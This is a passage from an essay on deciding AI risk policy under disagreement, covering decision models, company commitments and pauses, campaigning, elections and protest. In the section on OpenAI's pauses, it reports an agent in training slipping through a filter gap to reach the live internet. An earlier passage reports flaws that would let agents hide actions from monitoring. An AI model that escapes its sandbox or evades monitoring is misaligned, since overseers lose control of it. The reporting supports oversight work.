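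Others disagreed. Habryka said that in his circle, having worked on AI capabilities at one of the companies badly damages a person's reputation, while Garrabrant is widely respected. Another reader listed well-known writers on AI risk who had never worked for such a company, including Yudkowsky, and suggested that Garrabrant's work is too technical for a large audience. But most of those writers are little known to the general public, and journalists tend to prefer experts with inside experience of the systems.

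Ngo accepted that his years at DeepMind and OpenAI helped him gain an audience. He hopes small groups will learn to reward people who turn down such jobs, and he expects those groups to achieve more in the long run. Until that happens, a young researcher who wants to warn the public about AI companies has a strong reason to work for one first. Most who join for that reason will spend years helping to build the technology before they speak out, and some will no longer want to warn the public.

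## Choosing a policy when the risk is disputed

Governments and company boards have to decide for everyone while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas a researcher who turns down a job at an AI company decides mainly for themselves. Some critics suspect that the case for strict rules comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. If it did, policymakers would be right to distrust it, because the same multiplication can justify almost anything.

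### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The stranger in Pascal's mugging relies on the victim multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, and can make up for any doubt by threatening more people. Karnofsky's answer was to assign lower probabilities to larger claims. That doesn't help when the probability is known, as it is in a fair lottery, and philosophers disagree about what to do in that case.

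"Fanaticism" here means the view that a chance of a large enough prize is better than a sure benefit, however small the chance and however good the benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks there is no limit to how good an outcome can be is committed to this view.

The philosophers Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone who would die tonight but has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. That looks like a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10 to the power of 50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person will almost certainly die tonight.

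To avoid this ending, the person must either refuse one of the trades, giving up a prize ten times as large to avoid a very small extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas think both options are hard to accept, and that taking the gamble is too.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to let each extra unit of good count for less as the world's total rises. But then the right choice between two charities might depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, even though no donor can change that.

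A policymaker can decide what to do about AI without settling this dispute, because the usual estimates of the risk aren't tiny. The median estimates in the expert surveys are between 2% and 10%, depending on the question, and people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but they accept that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make preventing it a top priority for society. Their objection is to the number, so someone can agree or disagree with it without having a view on fanaticism.

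The objection is more serious when applied to one person's effect on the outcome. Suppose 10,000 people who work on AI safety together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each lowers it by one in a million on average, which saves an expected 8,000 of the people alive today. One in a million is a small probability, but it is a share of a substantial total, as one vote is a share of an election result.

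Someone with a private scheme has no such total to divide. They may have no better reason to say "one in a million" than "one in a trillion", and the scheme might just as easily raise the risk. If they break a promise or give up their savings because eight billion lives are at stake, they are in much the same position as the stranger's victim. Governments are less exposed to this problem, since a law that works could reduce the risk by whole percentage points.

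### When a strict policy pays

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100. A strict policy costs 5 whether or not the disaster happens, and cuts the loss to 40 if it does. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected losses are:

doing nothing: 100p

strict policy: 5 + 40p

The policy is worthwhile when 60p is greater than 5, so the risk p must be more than 1/12, or about 8%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should support it and someone who puts it at 5% should oppose it, even if they agree about everything else.

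Now suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the policy backfires, perhaps by driving development into secret projects, and raises the loss from a disaster to 130. The average loss in a disaster is then two-thirds of 40 plus a third of 130, which is 70. The policy is worth adopting only when 30p is greater than 5, so the threshold doubles to 1/6.

| Chance that the policy backfires | Average loss in a disaster | Probability of disaster needed |
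|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | More than 1/12 |
| 1 in 3 | 70 | More than 1/6 |
| 1 in 2 | 85 | More than 1/3 |
| 2 in 3 | 100 | Never pays |

In the last row, the policy does not change the average loss from disaster, so it just wastes 5. In this example, even a person who is certain that disaster is coming should oppose the policy if it is likely enough to backfire. The probability of disaster, which takes up much of the debate about AI policy, is therefore not enough to decide whether to adopt it.

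The policy's cost matters just as much. If it were 1 instead of 5 and the policy couldn't backfire, the policy would be worth adopting at any probability above 1/60, and someone who put the risk at 2% would support it too. People who think a disaster would mean extinction will object that a loss of 100 is far too small compared with a cost of 5. If the loss were 1,000 and the policy cut it to 400, the threshold would fall below 1%. But the larger the loss they assume, the more their argument depends on its size, and the more it resembles the stranger's argument.

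### Choosing without probabilities

Someone who distrusts all these probabilities can use minimax regret instead. Regret is the difference between the loss a person suffers and the smallest loss any option would have given them in the same circumstances. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| What happens | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from strict policy | Regret from doing nothing | Regret from strict policy |
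|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Disaster, policy works | 100 | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Disaster, policy backfires | 100 | 135 | 0 | 35 |

The largest regret is 55 for doing nothing and 35 for the strict policy, so the rule selects the strict policy. It would do so even if a backfire were almost certain, because it doesn't use the probability of each row. The result also depends on someone's guess about the worst case. If a backfire raised the loss to 160, the strict policy's largest regret would be 65, and the rule would select doing nothing.

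Adding another option can also change how the first two compare. Suppose a modest policy costs 1, cuts the loss to 70 and can't backfire. It has the smallest maximum regret, at 26, so it is now the choice under minimax regret. The strict policy's maximum regret has risen to 64, because the modest policy would have done much better in a backfire. Doing nothing, still at 55, now ranks above the strict policy, though nobody has learned anything new about either. Minimax regret is useful for finding the outcome a policymaker would most regret, but it is too sensitive to the list of options to settle a close choice.

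*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends keeping more of what experts know. Lohn separates randomness from ignorance. Someone rolling an ordinary die doesn't know which side will come up but knows what is on each side. He thinks that with AI, people mostly don't know what is on the sides.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three sides: one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the evidence rules out only the two blank sides. A person who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the sides they have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents the three unseen sides, and it shrinks as the person looks at more of them.

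Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers could show that people are mistaken about what they disagree on. In one study, a worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would then have much more evidence against it, and the worried group would be admitting to almost total ignorance. Nobody asked the groups whether they meant this, and Lohn doesn't claim that they did.

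Combining experts' answers is difficult with this method. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each treats the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If each assigns the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. The strict policy would easily pass the 1/12 test in the first case but fail it in the second under the formula that gives 4%. Lohn acknowledges that the available formulas can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

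He also expects ignorance about AI to produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures, which could encourage more aggressive policies. But almost any unfamiliar technology has a high Plausibility of disaster, so that figure alone is a poor reason for a ban and a better reason to fund research and testing, which reduce the ignorance. Burdensome restrictions should also require a higher Belief in disaster.

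### Four policies and the steps they need

Policies differ in how many conditions must hold for them to make people safer, and in what happens if one of those conditions fails.

| Policy | What has to go right | What happens if a step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing | Testers find the real problems; someone with authority acts on them | The risk stays about the same, though people may feel safer than they are |
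| Commitments triggered by set capabilities | Tests show when a model has crossed the line; the company keeps its word; the safeguards work | The company carries on with a model it had promised to hold back |
| An international halt | The main powers agree; they can detect cheating; the halt lasts; researchers use the time well | The benefits of AI come later, and secret or less careful projects may gain ground |
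| Racing ahead of rivals | A careful developer takes the lead; rivals don't speed up in response; the developer stays careful; it learns to make powerful AI safe in time; it can use its lead to protect everyone else | Dangerous AI arrives sooner, with less time to prepare |

If every step were 80% likely, the chance of complete success would range from 64% for disclosure to 33% for racing. These figures are only illustrative, because the number of steps depends on how one divides each policy. The last column, which shows what happens if a policy fails, is a better guide. Failed disclosure leaves people roughly where they started, while a failed race leaves them worse off than if nobody had tried.

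Outside testing has already found problems that a company missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. A regulator could require a second inspection to check the fixes.

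Companies have begun to accept closer inspection. In September 2026 Amodei called for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since started working with some, and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits.

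### How company commitments weakened

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model crossed a set capability level, such as being able to help make biological weapons. The company also promised not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless it could keep the risks acceptable, which most readers took as a promise to pause if necessary. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical".

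In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the language that implied a pause, explaining that its capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

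Competition was the other reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It moved protection against theft by the most capable governments to the second group. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

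In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They blame the company for not correcting people who thought the promise was binding. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to think it was better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

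In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. *Have we already lost?* (2026), by a writer who helped set out the original idea of responsible scaling policies, concludes that voluntary commitments by single companies are unlikely to hold. It adds that many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model.

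Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest policy is better than a false promise, but their reasoning also shows that no one can rely much on a voluntary trigger. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some revisions strengthened it; one gave the trust that helps oversee the company a say in choosing outside reviewers. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. It had always been free to do so, but the old policy had seemed to commit it to pausing. A law could stop companies from rewriting their promises, but it wouldn't make the tests any clearer.

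### OpenAI's pauses

Later in 2026, OpenAI showed that a company can pause training on its own. In July its models had attacked Hugging Face, and on 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some training for two weeks while it improved its defences. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The capability threshold led OpenAI to tighten its monitoring of Astra once it thought the model might have crossed it, without waiting for proof.

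The pause in September followed an incident on the 20th. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web to identify someone from clues in a blog post. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* explains that the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent looked for another way to get the answer. It found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's written safety case for the training run had assumed this couldn't happen.

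OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with most other tool use by those models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Staff had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and restarted training on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

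This is good evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to slow down, but weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, and engineers knew roughly what they had to fix. If a model behaved well in every test but its developers suspected that it was hiding its aims, they would have no filter to repair and no obvious point to restart.

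Anthropic then slowed down too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November the company paused general releases of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no particular danger had prompted it.

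*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead, which is a reason for someone other than the leading company to set the pace, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

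### Halting and racing

An international halt would avoid that problem by stopping every company, but it requires cooperation between governments that don't trust one another. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. His point about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt by democracies alone, but a much weaker one to the halt most campaigners want, which China would also join and inspectors could verify.

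The talks between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 produced a much smaller result. Amodei welcomed steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline is a form of disclosure between governments that can work even with little trust, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. If both governments used it honestly after a serious accident, they would have some evidence that a more ambitious agreement could work.

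Racing ahead requires the most guesswork. People who favour it usually explain how to gain a lead but say less about how to use one. A CSET report on the AI race argues that without a "theory of victory", an account of how a lead becomes a real benefit, a country may end up with impressive technology that does it little good. A safety-minded racer needs a similar account. They might plan to use a two-year lead for alignment research, for instance, but they would have to stop advancing while their rivals caught up.

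Amodei says his own strategy is different. He wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example that competitors copy, and he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He admits that this works best when the company leads and that leading also speeds up the field. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, but that he won't accept a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States. His plan therefore still depends on keeping a lead, which he wants to protect by restricting exports of advanced chips.

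### When modest measures are too weak

Disclosure and testing have wide support and do little harm if they fail. But if the danger is large, such measures may do far too little to reduce it. The earlier example shows when this objection holds. The table gives the expected loss from each choice.

| Probability of disaster | Do nothing | Modest policy | Strict policy, no backfire | Strict policy, 1 in 3 chance of backfire |
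|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 4.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 40% | 40 | 29 | 21 | 33 |

Someone who puts the risk at 40% and trusts the strict policy to work should prefer it to the modest one, because their expected loss is 21 under the strict policy and 29 under the modest one. If they think the strict policy has a one-in-three chance of backfiring, they should prefer the modest one. At a 40% risk, the strict policy is better only if the chance of it backfiring is below about 22%. So a person who wants drastic action has to show both that the danger is great and that the action would probably work.

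Modest measures can also make stricter ones safer to adopt later. After a year of working inside the companies, inspectors will know more about how to detect cheating, which will make a strict law less likely to backfire. Anthropic's plans include proposals for a "regulatory ladder", rules that become tougher as the risk grows.

Moving from modest measures to stronger ones takes time, though, and there may not be enough. In September, Amodei warned that misaligned AI agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. Modest measures can also make people complacent. Williams and Freund expect that if Anthropic published a report calling the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, the public would react much less than it would to a pause.

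Anthropic found the results of its own tests ambiguous, which makes the law's default rule especially important. If a law restricts a model only once testers have shown that it is dangerous, a company with inconclusive tests can carry on. If the law requires the company to show that the model is safe, the company can't proceed on the same results. Legislators could apply the second rule to the few most capable models and the first to the rest. That would give people who fear a catastrophe more protection than disclosure alone, but if the tests didn't improve, it might keep a harmless and very useful model off the market for years.

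## Candour, alliances and protest in campaigning

People who want a law requiring AI companies to prove their models safe disagree about how to ask legislators for it. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone can say so, or they can talk about a milder danger, such as terrorists using a chatbot to design a weapon, and hope that the resulting law also helps with the danger that worries them most.

The milder approach rests on an indirect argument, though it sounds more practical. The campaigner has to be right that the truth would put the legislator off, that the milder case will persuade, and that a law written for a smaller problem will help with the larger one. The legislator must also not notice that the campaigner is holding something back. Plain speaking can fail too, if the legislator decides that the campaigner is a crank, but then both of them at least know what they disagree about.

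### What plain speaking has achieved

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks many campaigners misjudge their listeners. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official where Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

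Before Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill in 2024, Soares had also advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to write tougher rules. A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson from the veto, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares points out that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. He thinks they hadn't heard the real reason for regulation, and that a request for annual safety reports looks odd coming from people who expect everyone to die. He admits that the episode fits both explanations.

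His book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), was a better test, because its title states their belief bluntly and they use it to argue for a worldwide halt. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. But few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Many influential people can evidently hear the blunt version without ridiculing it, though politicians take a much greater risk by agreeing in public than in private.

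The British campaign group ControlAI has tried the blunt approach on a larger scale. Its staff brief lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words" and then ask them to sign a public statement. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, reports that about three full-time advisers, who began with no contacts in Parliament, won 125 signatures in 16 months. Of the lawmakers who didn't already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a meeting. Zero Hour, a comparable climate campaign, took five and a half years to reach 246.

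The assessment comes from members of a group that, as they disclose, works with ControlAI, and lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. The statement is also milder than the briefings. It notes that prominent scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and it asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is well short of a halt. Signatures also don't guarantee legislation. Friends of the Earth got 412 British MPs to sign a motion on climate change, and Parliament then passed a climate law, but by May 2026 the House of Commons hadn't yet considered the amendment that ControlAI's supporters had proposed. The campaign is good evidence that lawmakers will engage with campaigners who talk about extinction, but weaker evidence that such talk changes policy.

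People with moderate views can be candid too. A commenter who rejects the thesis of Soares's book agreed with his advice, and suggested that people like himself say the threat is real and society should do more about it. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should say so. Soares objects to people who think the danger is large but tell others to worry "even if" the chance is tiny. Another commenter warned that this wording makes listeners suspicious because it sounds like Pascal's mugging. People who want to be believed should also say which of their claims are contested.

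### Making a halt discussable

If everyone avoids an option because it sounds unrealistic, nobody finds out whether it is. Until late 2022, people in AI safety seldom talked about deliberately slowing AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) pointed out a double standard: people had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Many people in the field credit her essay with making the subject respectable. She made the modest claim that the first guess about whether to slow AI down should be "probably", and that people should think hard before rejecting the idea.

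Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in many countries barely pursue human cloning, although no treaty requires them to hold back. These cases show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence on whether rival governments would give up a technology they expect to decide a war.

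She also doubts that AI developers are in a race that nobody can sensibly leave. In one of her models, two developers each choose whether to build powerful AI, and building reduces a developer's payoff by 1. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that reduces each developer's payoff by 10. If there is no catastrophe, a developer who built alone takes 10 from the other. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

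| This developer's choice | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so if both expect restraint, both can hold back without losing anything. But if they put the chance of catastrophe at only 5%, building alone brings a gain of 8, and building when the other builds brings a loss of 1.5 instead of 10, so both will race. However, 10 is a very small loss to assign to a catastrophe that might kill everyone. If the loss is set at 1,000, building alone has an expected loss of 41.5 even at 5%, and copying is best again.

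In this model, a campaigner can make restraint possible by convincing both developers that the danger is serious. But each developer must also trust that the other is holding back, which requires inspection or long experience of each other.

### Allies with other aims

Few people campaign about the risk of extinction from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It also cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Campaigners who want more supporters therefore look to people worried about their jobs, their children or a data centre behind the local school.

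Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues in the same article that Congress will pass something about AI regardless, and that the organised groups that show up will shape it. John Sherman, who runs a charity that warns the public about extinction, thinks campaigners have to take "side roads to get to the destination". An alliance between groups with different concerns can be honest. A campaigner who fears extinction can say so to a union that fears layoffs, and point out that both want outside inspectors in AI companies. The alliance becomes deceptive only if the campaigner pretends that layoffs are their own main concern.

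The harder problem is that allies may want different laws.

| Main worry | A law that would satisfy it | Likely effect on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Payments or guaranteed work for people laid off | None |
| Children's safety | Age limits and rules for chatbots | Very little |
| Electricity prices and noise | Limits on local data centres | Slower progress, unless companies build elsewhere |
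| Extinction | Compulsory testing, approval or a halt | Direct |

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued against such alliances in 2025. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he warns against "poisoned" wins, which bring quick success but a lasting bad reputation. If a broad state law drives three start-ups out of business, its opponents will blame the safety movement and cite the case in every later fight. He thinks teaming up with environmentalists against data centres, or with established firms that fear disruption, carries the same risk. He is equally doubtful about renaming AI safety "AI security" to please Republicans while keeping all the old demands, because politicians will recognise the same people asking for the same things. In the Transformer article, he adds that a movement that campaigns on everything may drop extinction from its demands once bargaining starts.

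Grace's essay partly answers this. She thinks people who only want to slow something down don't need allies who understand it, because badly aimed rules slow things down all the time. That supports the case for the alliance over data centres, as long as construction doesn't just move elsewhere. Yet the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Complaints about jobs or copyright also apply to many technologies that nobody expects to kill anyone. People who join a campaign for those reasons may leave satisfied once the company pays compensation, even if nothing has been done about the most dangerous models.

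Before joining an alliance, campaigners should ask what would happen if their allies got everything they wanted. If the most capable models would still be just as dangerous, the alliance is useful only for the attention and goodwill it brings, and campaigners should treat those as uncertain steps towards reducing the danger.

### The elections of November 2026

The American midterm elections tested both positions, because AI had become a popular issue. Leicht had written that voters supported AI safety when pollsters asked but never ranked it among their priorities. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, credits campaigners with turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children and data centres.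 The number of Democratic advertisements mentioning data centres rose from zero between 2020 and 2024 to 659 in this election.

Groups that wanted stricter rules did well. Two of them, which treat the power of the AI industry as the main problem, opposed ten candidates between them, including Jon Husted, whom both opposed. All ten lost. Nearly all were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the wave. The same is true of Public First, a network that backs safety-minded candidates in both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which is what would have happened if its spending had made no difference.

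Simple win counts are just as misleading for Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 41 of the 48 candidates the network backed won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of the 41 were in safe seats, and Gage finds that the network lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election.

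Voters opposed data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures that Gage counts. That is a victory for the alliance, though about half of the measures were in Ohio. None limited what a company may train, and the Cato Institute notes that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, but expects the new Congress to pass a strong law early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. If he is right, people who voted mainly about other things will have helped bring about the law that extinction campaigners wanted. The law would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, so Leicht's concern about AI safety becoming a one-party cause still matters, especially because most of the Republicans whom Public First backed won't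 be in the new Congress.

### Voting and giving on AI alone

Even a voter who thinks AI may end civilisation, and cares about it far more than anything else, needs to know how much one seat matters before voting on that issue alone. Suppose the voter values a strong AI law at 100, and prefers candidate B to candidate A by 3 on all other issues. A promises to support the law and is 80% likely to keep the promise. If A's seat would raise the law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, A's advantage on AI is 100 × 0.8 × 0.02, or 1.6, and the voter should choose B. If the chamber is closely divided and the seat would raise the chance by 5 points, the advantage is 4 and the voter should choose A.

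Donating to candidates based only on their AI policy is easier to justify than voting on that basis, because donors can support a candidate in another district and still consider every issue when they vote at home. But politicians don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

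The defeat of Alex Bores shows how hard it is to predict what a donation will do. Bores had written New York's AI safety law and made the subject central to his campaign for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and safety groups spent well over twice that in his favour. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, he lost the June primary by 35% to 39%. He had always been the underdog, because his opponent had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Yet the attack on Bores angered OpenAI's staff so much that the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. The safety donors lost the seat but may have done their rivals more harm than a victory would have, though hardly any of them can have planned it.

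One problem with safety money is that much of it comes from an AI company. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $40 million. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) describes a poll in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio in which about three-quarters of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by groups backed by AI companies or their executives. An advocacy group that campaigns against such money helped run the poll, so the figure may be too high. Still, voters who distrust AI money have no obvious reason to make an exception for Anthropic's.

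### Hunger strikes, blockades and a lawsuit

Some campaigners think elections are too slow. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi started another outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He made a smaller demand, asking Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Neither company agreed. Members of a small group called Stop AI have also blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

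A hunger strike is a candid form of protest, since few people would starve themselves for a belief they don't hold, but it proves nothing about whether the belief is true. The strikers mainly endanger themselves, so they need much less justification than someone who endangers others. But their plan depends on shaming an executive or impressing a public that may never hear of the protest. Trazzi's demand was well chosen in one respect, because a company gives up little by making a conditional promise, and the promise would help create the mutual expectation of restraint that Grace's model requires.

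People who block a door impose a burden on staff and passers-by who haven't agreed to it. In a democracy, protesters can sometimes justify that if they act openly, hurt nobody and accept the legal penalty. They still need some reason to think the disruption will win more support than it loses.

In November 2026, campaigners turned instead to an ordinary institution, filing a lawsuit to stop frontier AI development. In court, both sides can challenge the evidence, and a judge with no stake in the outcome decides. But the claimants have to show that existing law covers the danger, and if they lose, companies may cite the ruling as proof that what they do is lawful.

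### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Most experiments on disruptive protest concern causes other than AI safety. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which more extreme protest tactics reduced support for a movement, largely because people identified less with the protesters.

One group's tactics can change how people see other groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always the same, and a second group in the same movement, which varied in how radical it was. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, support for the moderate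 group rose because it looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

Some evidence also comes from real protests. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

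These results carry over to AI only in part. The benefit depends on people seeing a contrast between moderate and radical groups, and most people in Britain already knew that Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil were different organisations. Few could name a moderate AI safety group, so they may treat a blockade as the work of the whole movement, in which case the first study is the better guide. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a short description, so they are weak evidence about votes or laws a year later. Finally, climate and animal-rights protesters were trying to persuade a public that had heard the basic argument many times, whereas a protest may be the first thing someone hears about AI risk.

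Disruption seems to help most when moderate groups are well known and clearly separate from the radicals. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and 2024, suggests that the field had neither advantage then. Some experts complained, among other things, that their own movement was too insular and that it put people off with weird or extreme views.

### Violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that he had written online about the existential risk from AI. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on a public chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Police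 arrested two other people soon after over a shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no connection with him.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence", and others in AI safety quickly condemned the attack too. Many people outside the field joked about it or praised it online. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

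Even someone who puts the risk of extinction at 90% is not thereby committed to violence, because an argument that the danger is real does not show that a violent plan would work or be justified. Critics sometimes wrongly argue that anyone who truly expected extinction would turn to violence, and that peaceful campaigners must therefore be either insincere or dangerous.

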